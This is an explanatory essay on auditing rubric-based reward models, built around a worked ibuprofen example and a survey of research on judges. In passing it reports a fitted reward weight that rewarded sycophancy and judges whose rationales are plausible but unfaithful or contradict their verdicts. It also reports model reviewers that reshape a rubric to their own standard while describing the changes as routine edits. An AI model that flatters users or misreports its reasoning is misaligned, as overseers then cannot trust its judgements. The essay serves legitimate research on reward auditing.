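# Whether the rubric or the judge's reasoning makes a rubric-based reward model legible

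## How a rubric-based judge produces a reward, and what auditing it means

A rubric-based reward model is a language model that scores another language model's answers against written criteria. Developers use the scores to train the model that wrote the answers, mostly in areas such as medical advice or report writing, where no program can check if an answer is right. The model being trained is usually called the policy, and its answers are called responses. A reward model is any model that scores responses for this purpose. A judge is a reward model that reads a response and states its verdict in text. A rubric is the list of criteria the judge uses, and a rationale is whatever the judge writes about a particular response.

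People who build rubric-based reward models have credited both the rubric and the judge's rationale with making the reward auditable. A rubric applies to every response to a prompt, and sometimes to every response to any prompt, while the judge writes a new rationale for each response, which may not have influenced the score.

### How a score changes the policy

Training runs in a loop. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters (the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour) so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, boils the update down to a product:

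$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here θ is the parameters, the gradient term is the direction that makes response *a* to prompt *s* more likely, and Ψ is a number measuring how good the response was. The update makes the response more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if Ψ is negative. Most current methods compute Ψ by comparing the response's score with an average. For instance, in *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 responses to each prompt from a small open model and had GPT-4o-mini score them. They then updated the policy with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each score with the average for its group.

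At this step, Ψ keeps only the judge's score, so the criteria and the judge's reasoning affect the policy only through that score. Training uses each score relative to those of the other 15 responses, so it can reinforce a mediocre response if the others were worse.

### What a single number hides

The older kind of reward model, called a scalar reward model, outputs only a score, with no reason for it. To build one, developers collect pairs of responses, ask people which they prefer, and train a language model to give the preferred response a higher score. A small extra layer turns the model's final internal state into that score. The usual formula, named after Bradley and Terry, gives the probability that a person prefers response *i* to response *j* as σ(r<sub>i</sub> − r<sub>j</sub>), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Because the formula uses only the difference between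 scores, Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. A reward of 3.2 therefore means nothing by itself.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) argue in *Constitutional AI* that reading the training data would not reveal the standard either, because the method typically uses tens of thousands of human labels and nobody can grasp their combined effect, even when a developer publishes them. Odd preferences can go unnoticed among so many labels. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe annotators who, when ranking responses to messages about self-harm, favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help someone in another country. Correcting such a preference often means collecting the labels again.

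The other way to audit a reward model is to test the finished model from outside. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) gave ten open reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token (a word or word fragment) in each model's vocabulary as the answer, up to about 256,000 of them. The rankings differed starkly between models, even between models from the same developer. Among several disturbing findings, one small model scored "love" at about 4.3 and "blacks" at −9.25, close to "killers" at −9.31. Reward models are meant to score conversations rather than one-word answers, and these figures don't measure the size of the bias in ordinary use. But finding the bias took an exhaustive search, and Christian and colleagues can offer only a possible cause, a side effect of training models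 to be harmless.

### Judges with written criteria

A judge generates text, and its reward is extracted from that text. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes discriminative reward models, which map a response directly to a score, from generative ones, which write a critique that leads to the score. A judge doesn't need a rubric. Many developers just ask for a score out of ten, which leaves the standard as implicit as it is in a scalar model. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, describes the rubric as the standard and the judge as the evaluator.

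In 2022, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic wrote 16 principles about harmlessness and had a language model compare pairs of responses, each time under one principle drawn at random. They trained an ordinary scalar model on the resulting choices, so the principles affected the reward only indirectly. The claim that both the short list of principles and the model's step-by-step reasoning provide transparency comes from their paper. In 2024, Mu and colleagues at OpenAI objected that a principle like "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to decide what harmful means. Their rule-based rewards split a safety policy into yes/no propositions, such as whether the response contains a short apology, and added a weighted sum of the answers to an ordinary reward model's score during training. In July 2025, Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI applied the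 idea to medicine and science, with a separate rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. They presented this as an interpretable alternative to opaque preference-based rewards. Some judges now write their own principles for each query.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood pressure tablets. The policy writes a response of about 120 words, and a judge checks it against three criteria.

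| Criterion | Weight | Judge's verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the interaction risk | 5 | yes | 5 |
| Advises asking a pharmacist or doctor | 3 | no | 0 |
| Stays under 150 words | 2 | yes | 2 |

The judge also writes: "The response warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and work against the tablets. It never sends the reader to a pharmacist or doctor. It is well within the word limit."

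Gunjal and colleagues turn verdicts into a reward with a weighted average, and the survey gives the same formula:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

There are *k* criteria, w<sub>j</sub> is the weight of criterion *j*, and c<sub>j</sub> is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. The ibuprofen response gets a reward of (5 × 1 + 3 × 0 + 2 × 1) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 0.7. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length.

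Whether 0.7 is a good score depends on how the policy's other responses score. Suppose it wrote two more. One names the risk and sends the reader to a pharmacist but is 210 words long, and it scores 0.8. The other is short and sends the reader to a doctor but doesn't name the risk, and it scores 0.5. The average of the three is 0.67, so the original response is slightly above average, and training would make it slightly more likely even though it doesn't send the reader to a doctor or pharmacist.

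The record of this judgement has four parts. The criteria are the three sentences in the left-hand column. The criterion verdicts are the judge's yes, no and yes. The aggregation rule combines the verdicts into one reward, here using the weights and the division. An all-must-pass rule would have given the same response zero. The rationale is the text the judge wrote.

Real systems often leave a part out. Mu and colleagues instruct their grader to output only yes or no and use the probability of a yes in the sum, so the grader gives no rationale. One variant in *Rubrics as Rewards* gives the judge the whole rubric and asks for a single rating from 1 to 10, without asking for a verdict on each criterion or an explanation. In the ibuprofen case, an auditor would see the criteria and a rating of 7 but couldn't tell which criteria lowered the score.

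The record should also show the reward as it was actually computed. Gunjal and colleagues print a rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. Recommending about 150 mEq (a unit of dose) has weight 5, and a "pitfall" criterion about the risk of correcting too fast has weight −1, the smallest in the list. But their weighted-sum training runs used one fixed weight per category: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. The pitfall therefore counted for almost as much as the dose. The printed criterion also describes a fault, a response that "does not mention the risks", while a footnote explains that pitfalls are phrased positively, so that a yes earns points. Someone auditing from the printed rubric would get that criterion's weight badly wrong, and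 perhaps its sign too.

### Three questions for an auditor

Auditing a reward means trying to answer three questions from its record. What standard did the judge apply? Why did this response get this reward? If the reward is wrong, what should change? Legibility is how well a person can answer these questions by reading the record.

The criteria are the most direct source for the standard. A pharmacist who has not seen a single response can read the ibuprofen rubric and object that it omits kidney disease, or that "names the interaction risk" might pass a response that names the wrong one. Rationales are a poor substitute because each covers only the issues raised by one response. The pharmacist would have to read hundreds and guess at the rule behind them, as with human labels. However, the criteria show only the standard the judge was given, and the judge may have applied a different one.

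The verdicts and the formula fully explain how the reward was calculated. The response lost three of the ten points for the missing advice. It is harder to explain why the judge answered no. Suppose the response had ended with "your surgery can tell you more" and the judge had still answered no. The judge may have missed the sentence, treated a surgery as neither a pharmacist nor a doctor, or found the phrase too weak to count as advice. The criterion and the verdict would be the same in all three cases, so a reader could distinguish them only from the rationale.

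What to change depends on that answer. If the judge overlooked a sentence, the judge needs improving. If it read a criterion too strictly, the criterion needs rewording. If the verdict is right but the penalty is too light, the weight needs changing. If the response recommended a dangerous dose and still got 0.7, the rubric lacks a criterion. A judge can make the first kind of error even when the criteria are plain. Mu and colleagues compared their graders with 518 hand-labelled completions. On average, the largest grader agreed with the labels on 94% of propositions and the smallest on 44%.

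There is good evidence that at least the weights in a rubric can be used to steer a model. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 separately scored criteria and used a weighted sum of 89 of them as a reward. They then changed selected weights while keeping the prompts, candidate responses and training procedure the same. Raising the weight on conservative argument and lowering the weight on liberal argument by the same amount shifted three different models towards conservative positions, including on political topics left out of the training. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made the models more helpful but also more harmful, as one would expect. In a small audit of the weights fitted to AI feedback, the team also found one that rewarded sycophancy, meaning agreement with whatever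 opinion the user had stated. Penalising that behaviour made the trained models much less sensitive to users' opinions.

Gaebler and colleagues' method gives a policy much less room to exploit flaws in the reward than the loop described above, because they used each reward to pick the best of a fixed set of responses and trained the models to imitate the winners. Also, weights can correct only errors of emphasis, so they don't help when the judge misreads the response.

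### Faithful rationales and plausible ones

A judge's rationale explains its verdict only if it names what in fact determined that verdict. The standard treatment of this point is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper about explanations of language software in general. It separates plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately the explanation reflects the process that produced the decision. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states that an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the decision was correct.

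Suppose the ibuprofen judge marks down chatty responses. It answers no on the advice criterion for one of them and writes that the response "never sends the reader to a pharmacist or doctor". This is accurate, and any reader would accept it. But the judge would have answered yes if the same content had been written in a formal tone. An auditor who trusts the rationale will leave the judge unchanged, and the policy will keep learning to sound formal. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about a human judge in court, who reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend along with its explanation. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting, because the court acts on it.

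Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because if they understood the model that well they would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights, because the sensible-looking ones accompany correct answers, but the highlights show nothing about how the system decided. A judge's rationale could likewise help people catch its mistakes without showing how it decided.

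They also ask researchers to stop treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so it will fail on some input, and it is more useful to know how faithful a method is on particular tasks and inputs. That remains hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations (2026)* notes that researchers still rely on proxies with different assumptions, and that the conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

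### Before the verdict or after it

A language model writes one token at a time, computing each from all the text so far. The judge therefore computes its verdict partly from any rationale it has already written. A rationale written after the verdict cannot have influenced it. It may still be accurate, as a person's later account of a decision may be, but nothing in the process ensures that it is.

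Judging prompts differ in whether they put the explanation or the verdict first. A widely copied prompt that Lambert reproduces tells the judge to give a short explanation, then its verdict in a fixed format. The single-rating prompt in *Rubrics as Rewards* tells the judge to start with the rating, so any comment would come too late to affect it.

When Bai and colleagues had the model choose between options A and B without reasoning first, its probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that it was right about as often as its confidence implied. When it reasoned first, it usually stated which option was better, and the probabilities jumped to nearly 0 or 1, so the team forced them into the range from 40 to 60 per cent. The verdict did follow from the text, but only in the sense that a model that has just written that A is better will go on to choose A. The text may still omit what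 led the model to write that, which could be a preference for longer responses or for the one that came first.

Another result in the same paper supports this. At an earlier stage of training, the model criticised its own responses and then rewrote them. In samples from the largest model, the criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewrites were still generally less harmful. For large models, leaving out the criticism made little difference. Bai and colleagues kept it partly because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent. That is an odd reason to keep text that is often wrong and barely affects the outcome, though a model revising its own work differs from a judge scoring responses it didn't write.

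### Altering one part at a time

Neither a convincing rationale nor a sensible rubric proves anything about the judge, so the judge has to be tested by intervention, which means altering one part, holding the rest fixed, and checking whether the verdict changes accordingly. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an early form of this test, called erasure. If an explanation identifies certain words as decisive, deleting them should change the decision, while deleting words it treats as irrelevant should not. In the ibuprofen example, the test would look like this.

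| What changes | What should follow |
|---|---|
| The response gains the sentence "Ask your pharmacist first" | The advice verdict turns to yes and the reward rises to 1.0 |
| The length criterion becomes "under 100 words" | The length verdict turns to no and the reward falls to 0.5 |
| The weight on advice goes from 3 to 6 | The verdicts stay as they are and the reward falls to 0.54 |
| The rationale, written first, now claims that the response recommends a pharmacist | The advice verdict turns to yes, if the judge relies on its own text |

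If a formula computes the reward, the effect of changing a weight can be calculated without an experiment. If the judge gives one overall rating, that effect has to be measured, like the effects of the other changes. The result of altering the rationale is harder to interpret. If the verdict changes to match the altered rationale, the text influences the judge, as a faithful rationale written before the verdict should. But this also shows that the judge relies on the rationale over the response it is rating, and it doesn't establish whether the original rationale identified the real cause of the verdict.

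If the word limit drops to 100 and the judge still passes a response of 120 words, that one clear case is enough to show that the written limit is not governing that verdict. A verdict that changes as expected is weaker evidence, because alterations rarely change only one thing. The sentence about the pharmacist, for example, also makes the response longer and perhaps more cautious in tone, and the judge may have reacted to that. Auditors can address this by making many alterations, including some that should not change the verdict, and counting how often the judge gets each kind right.

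## Whether the written rubric sets the standard the judge applies

The argument for the rubric starts from the fact that it comes first. A developer writes the criteria before the judge sees any response, and the judge then applies the same words to every response. If its verdicts follow what the words mean, and the words leave little open, anyone who reads the rubric knows the standard behind the reward. That conclusion depends on three premises:

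- The criteria are fixed, and people can read them in advance.
- The judge's verdict follows the meaning of the criteria.
- The wording leaves the judge little to interpret.

The written rubric sets the standard the judge applies only if the rubric stays the same between training runs, the judge follows it, and its criteria are specific. If the rubric changes, someone who read last month's version may have the wrong standard in mind. If the judge ignores the criteria, it is applying some other standard, however clear the wording. And if a criterion is vague, a judge that tries to follow it has to fill in the rest, and readers can't tell from the rubric how it does so.

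### Reports with planted flaws

The best evidence that judges follow the criteria comes from Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*. They invented 12 small cloud-computing environments and wrote an inventory of the true settings for each. In every environment they planted two security problems, such as a payroll folder that anyone on the internet could read. The judge graded short security reports about these environments. Each environment had two correct reports and four with a single flaw: a missed problem, an invented problem, a problem placed on the wrong account, or an exaggerated impact. Because the team had planted every flaw, it knew the right verdict for all 72 reports.

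The judge read the inventory, one report and a list of yes/no checks, and the report passed only if every answer was yes. One rubric had six hand-written checks per environment. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the other from the inventories alone, with 12 checks per environment. The team also tried the same checks in different layouts and with three judges: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5.

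| Correct reports passed | Six hand-written checks | Twelve generated checks |
|---|---|---|
| As a yes/no checklist | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| As one paragraph | 97.9% | 4.2% |
| Each check scored 1 to 5 | 95.8% | 8.3% |
| Checklist, range over three judges | 95.8–100% | 0–4.2% |

Both rubrics caught every flawed report under the default judge, Sonnet. Changing the judge or the layout moved the pass rate by a few points, while changing the checks moved it by about 90 points. The generated checks were so strict because they required things outside the task. For example, one check required the report to recommend disabling anonymous access, so a report that only described the problem correctly would fail.

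The judge's individual answers for the storage environment fit the meaning of the criteria, which makes it unlikely that the judge simply says no more often when the list is longer or fussier. Under the hand-written rubric, the report that left out a logging problem failed only the check on logging. The report with an invented public folder failed only the check against unfounded exposures, and the one with an invented account of an attacker moving on to the finance system failed only the check against unsupported attack claims. Under a stricter version of the rubric, all three correct reports failed the same three checks, which concerned remediation advice, logging on a second account and minor safeguards such as resource locks. None of the reports covered those points.

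Asgari and colleagues repeated the comparison on RAGTruth, a public dataset in which human annotators marked claims that a response's source doesn't support. They used 160 responses, half of them faithful. When the judge gave a free-form verdict without a checklist, it passed 81% of the faithful responses and caught 88% of the unfaithful ones. With ten generic checks written by Opus, it passed only 41% of the faithful responses and caught 95% of the unfaithful ones. Just over half of the 40 faithful answers to questions failed the check against drawing conclusions or inferences beyond what the source directly supports. One question was why the software company Oracle has two chief executives. The annotators accepted an answer that they took over when the founder stepped down, but it failed two checks. Layout did matter on this dataset. With the same ten checks in a single paragraph, the judge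 passed 75% of faithful responses, a difference the team attributes to how the judge combined the checks. On a third dataset, of conversation summaries, ten checks had a milder effect, lowering the share of consistent summaries passed from 91% to 77%.

Someone reading these rubrics could have spotted that a check required remediation advice or forbade inference, but the overall strictness would have been much harder to see. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of correct reports, and the errors are independent, only about 60% of correct reports pass all ten. As Asgari and colleagues point out, none of those checks would look wrong on inspection. Ordinary accuracy figures can also hide the problem. One generated rubric passed under 6% of correct reports, yet it would have been 89% accurate on a test set in which nine out of ten reports were flawed. A rubric can therefore be a good record of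 what the judge looked for but a poor guide to how often good work will fail.

This evidence has some limits. All the judges were Claude models, so the small effect of changing the judge was shown only within one model family. The main comparison included only 24 correct reports. The judge was also given the inventory, so many of its checks only required looking something up.

### When a model reviews the rubric

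Developers often ask a model to check a rubric for gaps and ambiguities. Asgari and colleagues tested the effect of repeating this review, using an enlarged set of 108 reports. They asked the model to find ambiguities, gaps, checks that another judge might misread, and flaws that no check would catch. Four rounds of review by Opus reduced the share of correct reports that passed the hand-written rubric from 97% to 6%. A second run ended at 11%. Haiku's revisions also lowered the share to 6%, and Sonnet's lowered it to 64%.

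Most of the damage came from new requirements. Across all 12 environments, the original rubric had one check on remediation advice, and Opus's final version had 13. Each round brought the rubric closer to Opus's own standard for a good report, even though its notes on the changes read like sensible editing, with redundant checks merged and severity rankings added.

The same kind of review made a second rubric too lenient. The team had produced this rubric by showing 36 labelled reports to Opus. It included an open-ended check on whether the report mentioned every other weakness in the inventory, and this caught every omission that the rubric's author hadn't anticipated. In later reviews without labels, Opus deleted the check in nearly every environment, once describing it as vague. Sonnet turned it into a closed list of the items it expected. Haiku kept it but, in several environments, wrote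 the expected answer into the question. After these reviews, the rubric caught 25% and 8% of the unanticipated omissions in the two Opus runs, 25% with Sonnet and 67% with Haiku.

Testing the rubric against examples written by the model didn't help. In another experiment, Opus wrote test reports and the verdicts they should get, and the judge's verdicts matched on 71 or 72 of 72. But the rubric was still failing 94% of the correct reports, and the tests missed this because Opus had written its "good" reports to its own standard. One revision based on the 36 labelled reports raised the pass rate to above 80%. On the security reports, the only kind of unsupervised revision that did no harm was one that could delete or merge checks but not add any.

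This supports both sides of the argument about legibility. The rubric changed, so anyone who audited the first version would have been badly wrong about the fourth. But every change appeared in the text, and the verdicts changed with it. Someone comparing the two versions could have found the dozen new requirements for remediation advice without reading any of the judge's rationales. An auditor therefore needs the version used during a given training run, preferably with a record of who or what wrote each check.

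### Reversing a criterion

A more direct test of whether verdicts follow meaning is to reverse a criterion's meaning and see whether the verdict changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram et al., 2026) reports such a test on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The researchers took 1,000 conversations with responses from two other open models, Gemma and Llama, and used Mistral-7B, also an open model, to rewrite a criterion for each so that it meant the opposite. They inspected the rewritten criteria by hand. Since the conversation and response stayed the same, the verdict should have flipped every time. It flipped in 16.8% of cases for Gemma's responses and 32.2% for Llama's.

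The breakdown of the results is more informative than the headline figures.

| Judge's verdicts on a criterion and its reverse | Gemma's responses | Llama's responses |
|---|---|---|
| One met, the other not met | 168 | 322 |
| Both met | 8 | 31 |
| Neither met | 824 | 646 |

In nearly all the failures, the judge rejected both a criterion and its opposite. It almost never accepted both. This may be because the judge leans towards "not met" whatever the criterion is. Other judges have shown a similar lean. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three model judges agreed with human experts on 89–98% of the criteria that the experts marked as violated, but on only 22–49% of those marked as satisfied.

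The other possible reason is that some of the reversed criteria were not exact opposites. Suppose that "advises asking a pharmacist" became "advises against asking a pharmacist". A response that never mentions pharmacists meets neither, and a judge that rejected both would be right. The exact opposite would be "does not advise asking a pharmacist". Someone checking by hand for reversed meaning could easily miss the difference, and inexact opposites alone could account for many of the double rejections.

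It can't account for the results of the second test, in which Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion the same and changed the response. For each of 500 conversations, Mistral-7B wrote one response meant to satisfy a criterion and another meant to violate it. In the 493 usable pairs, the judge passed the first and failed the second only 37.7% of the time. It gave both responses the same verdict in 44% of pairs and got them backwards in the remaining 18%. A judge that tossed a coin for each response would get 25% of pairs right and 25% backwards, so this judge did only somewhat better than chance. Bagaria and colleagues concede that some of Mistral's responses may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended, but the criterion was still a poor guide to this judge's verdicts.

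### Predicting the verdict from the criterion alone

In the same paper, Bagaria and colleagues trained a small text classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion alone, without the conversation or the response. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on met and unmet criteria) was between 80% and 88%, depending on which model had written the responses. Guessing would give 50%. Both sides have cited this result. Longer criteria, and those containing words like "fail" or "not", were more likely to go unmet. Rubric text also predicted the verdicts on a second benchmark, made up of research questions.

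Bagaria and colleagues take this as a warning that the verdicts may reflect something about the rubric rather than the response. Asgari and colleagues cite the same finding as consistent with their view that the rubric sets the standard the judge applies.

The result is consistent with both, because criteria differ in difficulty. If the ibuprofen rubric included "names the enzyme that ibuprofen blocks", most responses to a patient would fail that criterion, and a classifier could learn to predict the failure without reading the responses. A perfect judge's verdicts would be predictable in this way, as would those of a judge that never looked at the response.

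Human graders are partly predictable too. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. The criterion being applied explained 15.8% of the variation in whether physicians marked it as met, while the identity of the physician explained only 2.4%. These figures can't be compared directly with the classifier's accuracy, because the physicians worked with 34 general criteria and Bagaria and colleagues used tens of thousands, most of them specific to one conversation. A fair comparison would require training the same classifier on physicians' verdicts for the same responses and checking whether the judge's verdicts were easier to predict.

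The classifier can show only that some criteria get a yes more often than others. This is still useful for designing a reward, because a criterion that every response to a prompt fails can't change how those responses compare, and so has no effect on training under a weighted average. But finding out whether the judge follows the criteria requires intervention, and Bagaria and colleagues say they ran the reversal tests partly because differences in difficulty could explain the prediction.

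### Renumbering the scale

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a subtler test in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, changing the form of a rubric but not its meaning. Many rubrics define a scale, say from 1 for very poor to 5 for excellent. They reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor, and left the criteria unchanged. A judge that follows the definitions should now give a 1 wherever it used to give a 5.

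Judges also disagree with themselves when they score the same response twice, so Kim and colleagues ran the original scale a second time and subtracted that noise:

$$\Delta = A_{\text{floor}} - A_{\text{flip}}$$

Here A<sub>floor</sub> is the share of responses that get the same score in two runs on the original scale, and A<sub>flip</sub> is the share that get the same score on the original and reversed scales, after converting the reversed scores back. If Δ is zero, reversing the scale made no difference beyond the usual noise between runs. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, Δ exceeded the paper's threshold of two percentage points in 30 of the 35 combinations.

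The effect varied widely between models. On a benchmark of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B repeated its own score 97.7% of the time but matched it only 80.8% of the time on the reversed scale. Agreement fell from 90.1% to 65.2% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 86.2% to 81.9% for GPT-5.4. Larger models did not reliably have smaller drops. The Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters had a bigger drop than the one with 27 billion on four of the five benchmarks.

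These judges mostly followed the new definitions, but the usual association between high numbers and good work still affected some scores. A judge that ignored the definitions and kept giving the same numbers would match itself only on responses it had scored 3, the midpoint. The measure counts a one-point shift as a full disagreement. A yes/no checklist has no numbers to reverse, but Kim and colleagues didn't test whether yes and no answers show a similar effect.

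Scores tended to change less on criteria that a judge could check against a source. For six of the seven judges, scores for whether a summary was consistent with its article changed least, while scores for coherence or relevance changed most. Kim and colleagues suggest that a judge without an external reference has to construct its own standard, so the numbers affect its scores more. They offer this only as a hypothesis. GPT-5.4 was an exception, showing the opposite pattern, and safety scores also changed a good deal despite fairly explicit criteria.

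### Why the results differ

The two main studies differ most obviously in the judge. One used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from an older generation, while Asgari and colleagues used Claude models released in 2026. Mu and colleagues had already found a wide gap in accuracy between large and small graders. A small model might plausibly often fail to apply a criterion correctly after a long medical conversation.

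The materials also differed. Bagaria and colleagues used a 7B model to write the reversed criteria and the contrasting responses, so errors by that model as well as by the judge affect their figures. The security reports were only a few sentences long, and each came with a list of the facts.

The interventions also tested different abilities. Asgari and colleagues added and removed requirements but never reversed one. To apply a new requirement for remediation advice, the judge only has to detect that the advice is missing. Reversing a criterion often introduces a negation, and newer judges can get those wrong too. While preparing their experiments for *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tried a HealthBench criterion that a response meets only if it doesn't ask the user follow-up questions. Given a made-up response consisting entirely of questions, both Claude Haiku 4.5 and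 GPT-6 Luna marked the criterion as met. Haiku's explanation correctly stated that the response should fail, but its verdict was the opposite. This was a single invented example, but it shows how a judge can interpret a criterion correctly and still record the wrong verdict.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Recent, capable judges seem to follow specific, positively worded checks closely, and small judges may not. The best test would be to give a strong judge carefully written exact opposites of the same criteria, but neither team did this. Until someone does, a developer can't assume that a rubric that works with one judge will work with another. This matters especially in training, where developers have to score so many responses that they have reason to use cheap judges. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, which showed the largest effect of any judge on three of the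 five benchmarks in the renumbering study.

### "Under 150 words" and "is helpful"

Even a judge that follows the criteria perfectly can get from them only the standard they contain. The ibuprofen rubric's 150-word limit is nearly unambiguous, since whether a hyphenated word counts as one word or two matters only for a response very close to the limit. "Is helpful" leaves nearly everything to the judge, which could pass the response for answering the question or fail it for not sending the reader to a pharmacist. Both verdicts would fit the wording, so the rubric doesn't show which meaning of "helpful" the judge chose. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that a model applying a term like "legitimate viewpoints" has to choose one of several defensible meanings.

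Asgari and colleagues provide the clearest demonstration because they tested both kinds of criteria on the same reports with the same three judges. With specific hand-written checks, the judges' pass rates for correct reports were within about four percentage points of each other. The team then switched to general ratings from 1 to 5 for groundedness, completeness and actionability, and passed a report only if it got a 5. The standard then depended on how readily each judge gave top marks. Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%.

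Judges from different developers also disagree about how to apply broad principles. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published constitution and had five open models judge whether responses in real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in over 85%. One dissenter among five is a low bar for disagreement, but the rule is hard to apply. For example, it is unclear whether a reply about a spreadsheet formula indicates any such desire.

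He and colleagues also told the judges to read each rule either broadly, by its purpose, or narrowly, by its text, and looked at the cases where the two readings gave opposite verdicts. Without such instructions, all five judges leaned towards the broad reading overall, but most leaned towards the narrow one for some rules, including a rule about being ethical and avoiding toxicity. Telling the judges how to interpret the rules usually reduced disagreement on the five most contested ones, although some approaches worked better than others. This suggests that many rubrics could easily be improved by stating how to read them.

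Judges given the same rules also disagreed in other comparisons. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three leading models checked 5,000 responses against OpenAI's published rules for its models. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% as problematic, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged about 36%. The researchers attributed most of the disagreements to different readings of the principles rather than to oversights. In *BMMS* (2026), GPT-4o broke a hard constraint in its developer's specification on 9, 14 or 17 of 40 test prompts, depending on which of three judges graded the responses.

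Judges' agreement with people also depends on the kind of criterion. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five judges and three people scored the same items. The judges' agreement with the people was 88% as high as the people's agreement with one another on a criterion with checkable answers, but only 58% and 66% as high on two more subjective criteria. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, judges agreed with the expert majority 78–84% of the time on whether a research plan addressed the stated requirements, and 50–66% of the time on whether its execution was clear.

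Specific wording doesn't remove the problem. For one environment, Asgari and colleagues had the judge check whether a report treats a certain public folder as expected. Four of the flawed reports never mention the folder, and the judge answered yes for three and no for the fourth. Nobody had specified how to grade a report that doesn't mention it. In *Autorubric* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded research reports on 931 individual criteria and agreed on 78.5% of verdicts. They agreed least on reports from the strongest system, which were presumably the hardest to fault.

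Physicians also disagree about whether a response meets a written criterion. They did so on 22.5% of the HealthBench cases that Borgohain and Mariathas studied, and value-laden wording in the criteria explained only about 1% of that disagreement. They tended to agree on clearly good and clearly bad responses and to split on those in between. They disagreed on 28% of cases when the conversation lacked information they needed, compared with 13% otherwise. Better wording couldn't have prevented most of this disagreement, because it was unclear how a particular response related to a particular criterion, and no one can fully anticipate that when writing a rubric.

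Where the wording is at fault, making it clearer can still produce the wrong standard. Han and Kim had five judges from three providers apply rubrics, found the clauses on which they disagreed most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite those clauses. On a set of news summaries, the rewrite raised agreement among the judges by 0.07 on a standard measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rewriting the same number of other clauses had almost no effect on agreement. But the judges' scores came no closer to those of human experts. The disagreements showed that a clause had more than one reading, but Opus had no information about which reading the experts intended. Han and Kim recommend using the judges' disagreements to find the unclear clauses, and a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

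## How verdicts on single criteria become one reward

Even when a judge answers every criterion correctly, the reward can still be hard to explain, depending on how the verdicts are combined into one number. If a formula combines them, anyone can recompute the reward. But when the judge reads the whole rubric and gives an overall rating, the record contains only the criteria and the total, not how the judge got from one to the other.

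### Three ways to score the ibuprofen responses

The ibuprofen rubric gives 5 points for naming the interaction risk, 3 for advising the reader to ask a pharmacist or doctor, and 2 for staying under 150 words. Each of the policy's three responses fails one criterion. The example is invented, including the overall ratings below.

| What the response gets wrong | Weighted sum | All must pass | Judge's overall rating |
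|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mention a pharmacist or doctor | 0.7 | 0 | 7 out of 10 |
| Runs to 210 words | 0.8 | 0 | 9 out of 10 |
| Doesn't name the risk | 0.5 | 0 | 2 out of 10 |

The weighted sum is easy to trace, but it lets minor virtues make up for a serious fault. The last response omits the one thing the user needed to know and still gets half marks. The all-must-pass rule is just as easy to trace and prevents this, but it gives all three responses the same score, so an algorithm that compares each score with the group's average gets no training signal from this prompt. The judge's ratings look the most sensible, but the record wouldn't show the reason for the 2. The judge may have given a missing risk warning more weight than everything else, or it may have marked the response down for something the rubric never mentions.

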